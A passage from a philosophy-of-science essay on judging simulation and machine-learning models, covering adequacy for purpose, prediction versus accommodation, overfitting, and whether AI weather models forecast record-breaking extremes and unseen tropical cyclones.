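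The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that Parker's standard is too demanding for climate models, because nobody can show that they predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. He proposed asking instead whether their results are real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that there is no good reason to rule out. Parker also replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that evaluators can fall back on it because the evidence for it is better. If they are still unsure whether a model is adequate for anything they care about, she calls this "an unfortunate epistemic reality" and does not count it against her view.

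That last reply is fair, because missing evidence is not a flaw in the evaluation method that reveals it. The easier purpose may be of limited help to the town, though, since it cannot work out how high to build from a list of possible surges. The statistician Leonard Smith makes a similar distinction in *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?* (2009). He considers the scientific value of climate models hardly in doubt but finds their value for quantitative decisions much more dubious. He also rejects the common assumption that numbers from the best available model must be worth having. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) likewise doubt that probabilistic projections like those of the British project UKCP09 can yet be trustworthy.

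Indirect testing is the most promising of Parker's replies, but it requires knowing which differences matter. Hills matter to a drifting plume because they change the wind, but the colour of the reactor building does not matter. Evaluators have to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the record or the definition of adequacy, and several philosophers argue that it can be much less than a complete theory.

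### What can stand in for a complete theory

Most new models reuse some existing parts. Winsberg argues that modelling techniques and assumptions earn their own credentials. Each time one of them helps to produce results that agree with accepted data, or a device that works, people have more reason to trust it. A programmer who simulates a new kind of explosion can rely on artificial viscosity because of its long record in other simulations, even though the new program has no record yet. But artificial viscosity's record covers only the state of the gas on either side of a shock, so a technique's credentials also depend on what it is used for.

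Measurements can also support one part of a model separately. Paul Edwards and Arthur Petersen, who have both written on the philosophy of climate modelling, preferred formulas derived from theory to ones based on observation. Lloyd objected that observations of clouds and laboratory experiments can also support a cloud formula, in addition to any support from the success of the whole model. Her objection is convincing as long as modellers do not later retune the formula to improve the model's overall fit.

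O'Loughlin and colleagues emphasise *component-level understanding*, the ability to attribute a model's success or failure to a particular part of it. They contrast this with knowing a model's score and with knowing which inputs its outputs depend on. When scientists restored CESM2's older formulas for cloud particles, the ice-age simulation behaved normally. They then found and corrected wrong values for the concentrations of those particles. In 1995 Gleckler and others had traced a different error in a similar way. Several atmospheric models implied that the southern oceans carried heat towards the equator rather than towards the pole. When the researchers replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the implied direction was correct.

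In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) argues that such understanding makes models more credible because it lets scientists answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone using a model for a new purpose needs this kind of knowledge. In both cloud cases, however, the understanding came after the model failed, so it helped scientists repair the models but not foresee the failures.

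An experiment with neural networks comes closer to providing a reason in advance. Tom Beucler and colleagues trained three networks to imitate the effects of convection in a simulated world covered by ocean. One network had no physical constraints, one was penalized during training for breaking conservation laws, and one contained layers that forced it to obey them. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like that of its training data but the least accurate in a climate 4 degrees warmer, where its typical violation of the conservation laws rose from about 20 to about 550 watts per square metre. Choosing a network by its accuracy in the familiar climate would therefore have meant choosing the least accurate of the three for the warmer one.

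O'Loughlin and colleagues consider the network with the built-in laws the most trustworthy, because its builders know that it will satisfy those laws in any climate. But the penalised network also did well in the warmer climate, so the experiment does not show that a model needs an intelligible component to predict well. Such a component does give people a reason to expect part of a model's success before they test it.

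### Trusting the procedure around a model

Large learned models often have few interpretable parts. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) argues that scientists can still draw reliable conclusions from them if they build the right procedure around the model. He discusses generative models, which produce complex outputs such as molecular structures or weather maps. These models sometimes *hallucinate*, by which he means that they misrepresent the target in unintended ways that do not come from the training data or the input. He argues that no amount of retraining will entirely prevent this, because the training data can never settle every case the model has to cover.

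His main example is AlphaFold 3, a successor to AlphaFold 2 that also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules. Some stretches of a protein have no stable shape, and the model may wrongly predict a compact one. Its developers reduced this problem by adding training examples from an older model that predicts loose loops for such stretches. This did not eliminate the errors, so they also check the model's output. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures, and a ranking step lowers the rank of those in which atoms overlap too much. It also favours candidates that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because biochemists know that disordered stretches tend to be exposed. The user receives the top-ranked candidate with a confidence score for the area around each atom.

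A little theory is therefore useful even though it doesn't explain how proteins fold. But the confidence scores need their own record of accuracy, because part of the network learned to produce them. AlphaFold's developers tested whether low scores identified disordered stretches, using proteins that were not in the generative part's training data. Scientists who rely on the scores are trusting the results of that test as well as the chemistry.

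Weather forecasting needs a different safeguard. A system called SEEDS takes a few forecasts from a conventional weather model and generates hundreds more, typically 512, with much less computation. A generated forecast could be physically impossible, for example if the temperature of a layer of air does not fit the drop in pressure across it. SEEDS's developers could not rule this out for individual forecasts, and there are too many possible inconsistencies to test for them all. Five faulty forecasts out of 512 can change the estimated probability of rain by at most about one percentage point, but 150 that all show rain could inflate it by as much as about 29 points. Users therefore also need evidence about the whole set, which the developers obtained by comparing its probabilities with past weather withheld from training.

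In Parker's terms, Rathkopf evaluates the method of using a model rather than the model itself. Parker allows for this, noting that the tool under evaluation may be a whole forecasting system. Rathkopf does not think the system's past success is enough to justify trust either, because scientists need background knowledge to judge whether new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that affect performance. He concludes that such a method may be impossible to build where knowledge of the target is immature. Chemists can reject a structure because its atoms overlap, but economists have few comparable rules for rejecting a simulated response to a tax that no government has tried.

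## Whether success on data used to build the model counts

The engineers who corrected the surge model's forecasts chose their correction to fit six past storms, so its close match with those storms is less impressive than six correct forecasts would have been. Philosophers call this kind of match *accommodation* and contrast it with prediction. Under Roger White's 2003 definitions, a theory that entails a true datum accommodates it if the theorist constructed the theory to entail that datum, and predicts it otherwise.

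Modellers tune nearly every simulation model to something, so anyone judging a model's successes needs to know how much the tuned ones are worth.

### Why an old fact can still be a prediction

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos used a simpler test, counting a fact as a novel prediction only if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains why most philosophers gave this test up. Long before general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. According to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use this fact to construct his theory. By White's criterion, the theory therefore predicted the shift. It is hard to see why the date of a measurement should affect how strongly it supports a theory.

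The same applies to a *hindcast*, in which modellers run a model over a past period and compare its output with the record. A hindcast of a flood in 1990 is a prediction if nobody used that flood to build or tune the model. If modellers retune a model to last winter's storms and then score it on them, the match is accommodation, even though the storms came after the model's first version.

A correct forecast made in advance is evidence that the forecaster has a good method, but this evidence matters less when people can judge the method directly. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person announces the results of 100 coin tosses in advance, and the first 99 turn out as announced. Another watches the same 99 tosses and then guesses the last one. Most people would trust the first person's forecast of the last toss far more, because 99 correct forecasts are very unlikely to be luck.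 But Marc Lange noticed that the difference almost disappears if the coin has alternated strictly between heads and tails, since anyone can then see the pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of prediction and data matters.

White's own criterion faces a similar objection. Two programmers might write identical flood models, one by fitting the program to past floods and the other without looking at them. Both programs will forecast the next flood identically, so it seems odd that the past floods should support one more than the other. White answers that how a theorist arrived at a theory is evidence of how well they aim at the truth, much as an archer's hits are evidence of skill. If the programmer designed the model to match the old floods, the design explains the match. If the programmer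 didn't, a good explanation of the match is that their methods tend to produce accurate models. Knowing how a model was built is most useful to people who can't judge the program by reading it, as is usually the case with an opaque simulation.

### Fitted evidence is sometimes strong evidence

Some philosophers have gone further and denied that evidence can ever support a hypothesis built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such evidence never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn containing black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the urn's tickets are black comes straight from the draws, yet they support it very well.

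Deborah Mayo, whose idea of severe tests came up in connection with the surge model, identified the mistake in Giere's argument. Although the method was certain to produce a figure that fitted the draws, whatever they were, a false figure was not certain to fit them. For example, if only 10% of the tickets were black, 300 black draws in 1,000 would be almost impossible.

Mayo accepts that fitting can also mislead. One study compared many features of infant training, such as weaning, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and reported the strong correlations. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated pairs and reports every result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about five will look like discoveries. The urn example avoids this problem because it has one unknown number and a well-understood method of drawing. Simulation models have many adjustable parameters, so they are often closer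 to the infant study than to the urn.

### What overfitting does to a comparison

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a model to data already in hand, is defective only when the methods used fail to guard against *overfitting*. A model overfits when it follows the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern.

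Suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for each weight hung on it, and readings of the stretch have a typical error of 1 cm. A student takes five readings and fits two curves to them, a straight line and a quartic. The quartic, a polynomial with powers up to the fourth, can pass through all five points. The student then takes a second set of readings with the same weights.

| Weights | First reading (cm) | Line | Quartic | Second reading (cm) |
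|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.0 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.4 | 9 | 11 |
| **Sum of squared errors, first readings** | | 3.1 | 0 | |
| **Sum of squared errors, second readings** | | 6.9 | 11 | |

The quartic fits the old readings exactly but predicts the new ones clearly worse than the line does, because it also fits the errors in the old readings. Both curves are less accurate on the new readings than on the old, but the quartic loses much more accuracy.

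In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate this drop without taking new readings. His criterion scores a family of curves by

score = log L − k

where L is the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data, log is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. With an error of 1 cm, log L is minus half the sum of squared errors, plus a constant that is the same for both curves and can be left out. The line has two parameters and scores −3.1/2 − 2, or −3.55. The quartic has five and scores 0 − 5, or −5, so the line wins. The second readings bear this out. On them, minus half the sum of squared errors is −3.45 for the line and −5.5 for the quartic, close to Akaike's estimates.

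Hitchcock and Sober use the criterion to compare two imaginary scientists. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers on all the data. If Akaike scores are available for both theories, it makes no difference whether a theory predicted data or was built on them, because the scores already account for overfitting. But if nobody knows what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and there is no such evidence about Annie.

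The Akaike criterion has limits that matter for simulation. Norton (2012) stresses in *Simplicity in Model Selection* that its derivation assumes the true system lies within the family of models being tested, and in general it also needs a large data set. The criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. With six weights, the quartic predicts a stretch of 23 cm and the line predicts 11.1 cm. The true value is 12 cm, but the line does well only because the spring keeps behaving as before. If the sixth weight bent the spring permanently, the student could not have predicted that from the Akaike score.

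Norton also shows that a modeller can avoid the penalty by fixing a parameter at its best-fitting value and no longer counting it as adjustable. If the student fixes three of the quartic's coefficients, its score rises from −5 to −2 and it scores higher than the line, although the curve is the same. Many constants in simulation models were tuned years ago and now appear in the program as fixed numbers. Counting the adjustable parameters of such a model requires knowing how it was built, so a test on data its builders didn't use is often a better safeguard than a penalty.

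### Tuning and testing with the same data

Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that scientists can legitimately use the same observations both to tune a model and to build confidence in it, though climate scientists often say they should not. In the Bayesian approach, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first than under the second, and the same calculation is used both to tune a model and to test it.

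Their illustration compares two families of curves, y = at + b and y = at² + b, where a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 versions. Suppose that the 16 versions within each family are equally plausible at first, that the typical error is 1, and that someone observes y = 3 at t = 1 and y = 5 at t = 2. Averaged over the versions in each family, these observations are about 2.2 times as probable under the straight-line family as under the other. If the two families start out equally probable, the probability of the straight-line family rises from 50% to 69%. Within that family, the probability of the version with a = 2 and b = 1 rises from 6% to 35%. The two observations therefore tune the parameters and support the family at the same time, and the calculation uses them only once.

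The calculation averages the fit of all the versions in a family, not just the best one, so a family gets no credit merely for being able to fit anything. A very flexible family usually has many versions that fit badly, which lower its average. It would be a mistake to count the same two observations twice, multiplying 2.2 by 2.2 to get odds of nearly 5 to 1.

Worrall has suggested a stricter rule, that data used to set a parameter support only the resulting version of a theory and not the general theory behind it. For instance, when sodium light passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of light and dark bands, and a physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. The wave theory could have fitted any spacing with some choice of wavelength, so Worrall is right that the spacing gives the theory little support. Steele and Werndl are also right that this is not true of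 all tuning, because some families of models fit the data badly even after tuning, or fit them only with implausible parameter values.

One of their examples is a 2002 study in which Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones, such as volcanoes. Harvey and Kaufmann used the same temperature records to compare the models and to estimate climate sensitivity and the cooling effect of aerosols. All the best-fitting models included natural influences. Including them also halved the range of plausible aerosol effects, from between 0 and −3 watts per square metre to between 0 and −1.5. The same records therefore supported the models with natural influences and narrowed the range of their parameters.

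Steele and Werndl set three limits on their defence:

- **Evidence that scientists have already used.** If they chose which models to consider because those models could match the temperature record, the record has already raised the models' plausibility. Using it again would be like a detective who suspects a visitor because of an earring at the scene, and then becomes surer of the visitor's guilt because of the same earring.
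- **Data that are irrelevant to the purpose.** If the parameter values that will matter in 2100 are independent of the past ones, the past record is equally probable on every hypothesis about 2100 and cannot favour any of them.
- **Alternatives that nobody has thought of.** The record may favour one model over another, but to raise confidence in the better one outright, scientists also need to know how probable the record would be if every model on their list were wrong. Nobody can calculate that for a hypothesis that nobody has specified.

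Setting aside part of the past record for testing would not remove the second or third problem, because the test data would come from the same past as the rest. Steele and Werndl's defence is sound, but it is hard to apply to models tuned by hand. The Bayesian calculation requires a range of parameter values that were plausible before anyone looked at the data. Harvey and Kaufmann wrote down such ranges. When a weather centre adjusts a snow threshold until the forecasts improve, there may be no such range.

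### Whether a learned model's successes are predictions

In machine learning, "prediction" means any output a model gives for an input, so a model "predicts" even the cases it trained on. Pizzochero and Ratti ask how many of these outputs are predictions in White's sense in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026). White described theorising as selecting a theory from a shelf, and training similarly selects one setting of a network's parameters from all the possible ones. So a correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input.

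Pizzochero and Ratti trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They used up to 32,000 small tissue images that pathologists had labelled, all from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They withheld two of the hospital's ten slides for testing. They also tested the network on all 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher cancer score to a random cancerous image than to a random healthy one. Over five training runs, the AUC averaged 0.98 on the withheld slides and 0.94 on the second hospital's images.

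Pizzochero and Ratti think a correct answer can count as accommodation even though the network had seen none of these test images, because training selects a model for patterns and not for individual images. They take the idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every data point. A new image from the first hospital contains the patterns of cancer and of that hospital's staining, and training selected the network for both, so they call a correct answer on it a pure accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but has unfamiliar staining, so a correct answer is a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A pure prediction would need an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer on such an image would be luck.

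To place an output between the two extremes, they measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's own internal representation. The network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. The *prediction score* is

S = D/√2

where D is the average distance from the tip of the new image's arrow to the tips of its k nearest neighbours among the training images. S is 0 if the arrows coincide and 1 if they are at right angles, since the distance is then √2.

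With k set to 10, the median score for correct answers at the second hospital was 0.11, an angle of about 9 degrees, and nine in ten scored below 0.21. For wrong answers, the median was 0.19, or about 15 degrees. Among correct answers, the network's confidence was nearly total up to a score of about 0.15, then fell steadily as the score rose. The outputs with the highest scores, which were the most like predictions, were therefore the most likely to be wrong.

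Pizzochero and Ratti then checked a much larger model, ESM-2, which has 650 million parameters and was trained to fill gaps in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They took 300 proteins that had entered a public database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. ESM-2 filled 5,583 of the gaps correctly. Its training set was too large to compare in full, so they used a sample of 10,000 sequences, which can only make the new proteins look less familiar than they were. Even so, the median score was 0.17, and nine in ten scored below 0.23.

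They conclude that most successes of learned models lean strongly towards accommodation, and argue that this undermines the no-miracles argument for such models, because training already explains why they succeed on familiar patterns. They allow that a model can discover something new, such as a link between images and disease that no theory had supplied.

The argument may prove too much, since Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight also relied on patterns in gravity already present in older data. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that Einstein's theory also had to satisfy principles that did not come from those data. By the same reasoning, a weather model built on conservation laws can make forecasts that are more prediction-like than those of a network trained on data alone.

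The evidence for Pizzochero and Ratti's general conclusion is weaker than the argument about patterns. They say that the score is for comparing outputs, but their claim that *most* successes lean towards accommodation treats it as an absolute scale. Nobody knows what an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a street, would score, so it is unclear whether a median of 0.11 is low, even though it is far below 1. The score also barely differed between hospitals. With k set at 1,000, the median for correct answers was 0.18 on the first hospital's withheld slides and 0.19 at the second. They take this as a sign that the second hospital's images were familiar too, but it could also mean that the score misses differences in staining. The finding that wrong answers score higher is more secure because it only compares outputs, although it comes from a single trained network. They did not report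 scores for ESM-2's wrong answers, so the protein check does not show whether the finding holds for that model.

### What a held-out test still shows

The AUC of 0.98 is still the better guide for the first hospital, even if correct answers on the withheld slides are accommodations. Its doctors want to know how the network will do on new images that the same laboratory has prepared in the same way, and they benefit if the network has learned that laboratory's patterns. The statistical guarantee for a fixed model tested on random cases does not depend on whether its successes are classed as predictions. Similarly, the second set of spring readings was a fair test of both curves for weights between one and five.

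The test on withheld slides shows much less about other hospitals. A network that relied on a quirk of the first hospital's staining could do just as well on those slides and fail elsewhere. Pizzochero and Ratti rightly treat the 0.94 as stronger evidence that the network has learned something about cancer, though they regard most of those successes as accommodation. Learned weather models need a similar test on weather unlike any in their training data.

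A held-out test also becomes less informative if people use it to choose the model. Suppose developers test 100 models on the same 1,000 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 92% by luck. The groundwater modellers who readjusted a model after each failed test had the same problem, and developers who train an AI system on cases like those in its test create a related one. Pizzochero and Ratti avoided this problem by not using the withheld slides to choose anything. The two slides yielded between 4,264 and 14,670 images, depending on the run, but the test was effectively smaller than that because images from one slide share a patient and a batch of stain, so they are far from independent.

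Once the network is in use, a hospital could also send images with high prediction scores to a pathologist, since the network is more likely to be wrong about them. But the score measures distance from the training images in the network's own representation. If a new stain caused the network to represent diseased tissue as similar to healthy tissue, the image could be close to the healthy training images and get a low score.

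## Whether success carries over to conditions not seen before

Researchers can test by experiment whether a learned weather model extrapolates. The model gets its rules from past weather, so they can remove one kind of weather, such as hurricanes, from its training data, retrain it and see whether it can still forecast that kind. They cannot do this with a physics-based model, because its equations do not come from a particular set of storms.

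### A model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. They prepared five versions of these data and trained five models on each from different random starting values, for 25 models in all. Then they tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

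| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but none of the strong storms | About as good |
| All tropical storms of roughly Category 3 or above removed (also a quarter of the data) | Failed |
| Strong storms removed only in the western Pacific | Partly successful in the western Pacific |
| Strong storms removed only in the North Atlantic | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

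The random removal rules out the explanation that the third group failed because it had less data.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a single day. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold for Category 5 at 970 hectopascals (hPa). The models trained on all the data forecast Lee's intensification about a day late, but in almost all their forecasts the pressure fell below that threshold. The models trained without strong storms all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for the whole five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. These models failed in the same way across the 20 storms. Even when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they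 weakened it towards the intensities in those data.

Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on large-scale winds. This is a clear example of what Duede had warned about, that models with equal test scores can behave differently in use.

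Every training set still included examples of very low pressure. Sun and colleagues cut the tropical data at 988 hPa but kept winter storms outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below that level. Those storms did not help, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat of condensing moisture and has its strongest winds close to the centre, whereas a winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and can combine very low pressure with light winds.

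Training on strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that every Pacific test storm would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on the full data. Some of the remaining gap may come from having fewer examples, since about half of the strong storms were in the western Pacific.

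Sun and colleagues also checked whether the successful models had picked up a basic piece of storm physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure in a tropical cyclone roughly balances the outward forces that come from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre, the surface must rise outwards by about 5 m per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. The forecast storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, and the models trained on all the data were no closer to it than the models that failed. The good forecasts therefore did not depend on getting this balance right, and enforcing it might not have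 improved the bad ones.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Learned models in everyday use have Category 5 storms in their training data, so the practical worry is weather more extreme than anything in the full record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. It counts a value as a record if it is more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells.

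Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. The underestimate grew with the margin by which a record exceeded the previous one, as if forecasts for each place were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. HRES had much less of this bias. The results for 2018 were similar, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

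In October 2026, several groups replied that much of the difference came from Zhang and colleagues' scoring method. The difference may therefore be weaker support than it seems for the view that trust must rest on known laws.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the events that turned out to be extreme rewards forecasters who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose a town's record high is 40 °C and 100 days begin with the same kind of weather. The temperature reaches 42 °C on 10 of them and 36 °C on the other 90, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be which. A careful forecaster predicts the average, 36.6 °C, every time, while an alarmist always predicts 42 °C.

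| Root-mean-square error | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| On the 10 record days | 5.4 °C | 0 °C |
| On all 100 days | 1.8 °C | 5.7 °C |

An alarmist forecaster looks perfect when judged only on record days. GraphCast and similar models are more like a careful forecaster, because training that penalises squared error pushes their predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as the real one and is sometimes more extreme.

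Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even the soft ceiling may be partly an effect of selection. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 39, 41 or 43 °C, and a forecaster correctly gives the mean, 41 °C. On days above 40 °C the average temperature is 42 °C, so the forecast looks one degree too low. On days above 42 °C it looks two degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the severity of the event even though the forecast mean was correct.

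Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and took some precautions. They reported scores for all weather as well as for record-breaking weather, and measured false alarms. They also compared forecasts using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, so that the outcome played no part in the selection. HRES still performed better, though on a much smaller set of events.

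Zhang then joined a study that examined the scoring directly. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several scores to one set of forecasts for 2022, this time including a newer learned model called Aurora. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models did as follows, averaged over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

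| Model | Records correctly forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records partly because it forecast so many. On a score that ignores false alarms, it generally did best for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. A second score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and on it HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. A third corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it, and there HRES no longer had a consistent lead. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had used this third approach on forecasts for 2020 and found that those from GraphCast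 and Fuxi usually contained the most information about extremes, even at record levels.

The right score depends on the purpose, as Parker would expect. If a missed heat record costs a city ten times as much as a false alarm, the total cost per 100 records, in units of one false alarm, is 47 × 10 + 99, or 569, with HRES and 73 × 10 + 11, or 741, with Aurora. If the two mistakes cost the same, the totals are 146 and 84, and Aurora is clearly better. HRES becomes the better choice when a missed record costs a little over three times as much as a false alarm. The city could also issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but cause more false alarms.

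### Forecasts that give probabilities

Much of the trouble comes from asking for a single predicted value instead of probabilities. Newer learned models give probabilities by producing a set of possible forecasts, as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble does. A suitable score then penalizes exaggeration. In the example of the 100 days, a forecaster who always gives a 10% chance of a record has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. One who always gives 100% has an error of 0.9.

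Van Velthoven and colleagues used scores of this type to compare four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. Two days ahead, all four were 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. At ten days, the gains were only 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. The learned ensembles did less well on wind. Three were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at two days, but the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three were also about 5% worse than the physics ensemble for winds far beyond the old record.

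A better score on records does not always mean better forecasts of the records that occur. About 99% of the improvement in heat forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the four, came from giving fewer false alarms when no record fell. When heat records did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics ensemble's. For the most extreme heat, the learned models' lead at two days grew to more than 55%, but this is based on only 28 cases, and the physics ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. The cold records are better evidence that learned models can forecast rare events when they happen. On the most extreme cold records, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics ensemble.

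A separate study of heat supports the main result. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that two learned ensembles were 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble at forecasting three days ahead whether a heat record would be broken. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every one of the physics ensemble's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than all the physics forecasts issued 12 hours earlier. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share of such misses to between 9% and 16%, so the misses had more to do with bias and too narrow a spread than with the equations. The learned models still had better overall scores for records than the corrected ensemble.

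Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast the most extreme heat far too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely. The studies looked at different degrees of extreme heat and also checked the forecasts against different data. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, and Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analyses, which have finer detail. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analyses, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble on heat that narrowly exceeded the old record.

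Thermometer readings are a more independent check. At 5,778 weather stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics ensemble on heat records three days ahead, and 19% better three and a half days ahead, when the forecasts were for daytime in most land areas. The result for heat is therefore unlikely to be only a product of the reference data.

Wind remains the weak point. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But the peak winds in both FGN and GenCast were too weak. The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates tropical cyclone winds, and a model trained on it will tend to do the same. The newer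 models did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure in a storm, with a correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational analyses. This is a looser test than the force balance that FourCastNet failed, since winds can strengthen as pressure falls and still be too weak throughout.

### Local records and new dynamics

None of this overturns the result of the experiment with the missing storms, because the replies object to comparisons between different kinds of forecast, such as an average and a single simulated course of the weather. Sun and colleagues compared models of the same design on the same storms, with the same starting states and reference data. All 25 models learned to forecast averages, so averaging cannot explain why only some of them failed. Sun and colleagues selected storms that became extreme, which could favour a model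 that strengthens every storm. But the models trained on the full data did about as well as the others on weak storms, so they were not simply strengthening every storm.

It is still unclear how widely the result applies. Sun and colleagues tested one older model and one kind of event. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because these learn in much the same way, but that is a conjecture until somebody repeats the experiment with one. Wessel and colleagues say their findings do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and suggest looking for them with experiments of this kind.

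The success on heat records and the failure on storms are compatible, because a local record may resemble weather from other places or months in the model's training data. The studies of heat records define a record separately for each place and month. A temperature that breaks a town's April record may be normal there in June, and 40 °C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville. The training data for a global model may therefore include thousands of similar examples.

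The rainfall that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was about twice the highest amount in the training data for the region, yet two learned models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that Sun and others call this "translocation", meaning that the model transfers what it has learned from similar events in other regions. The models that forecast Pacific typhoons after training on storms from other oceans also transferred what they had learned.

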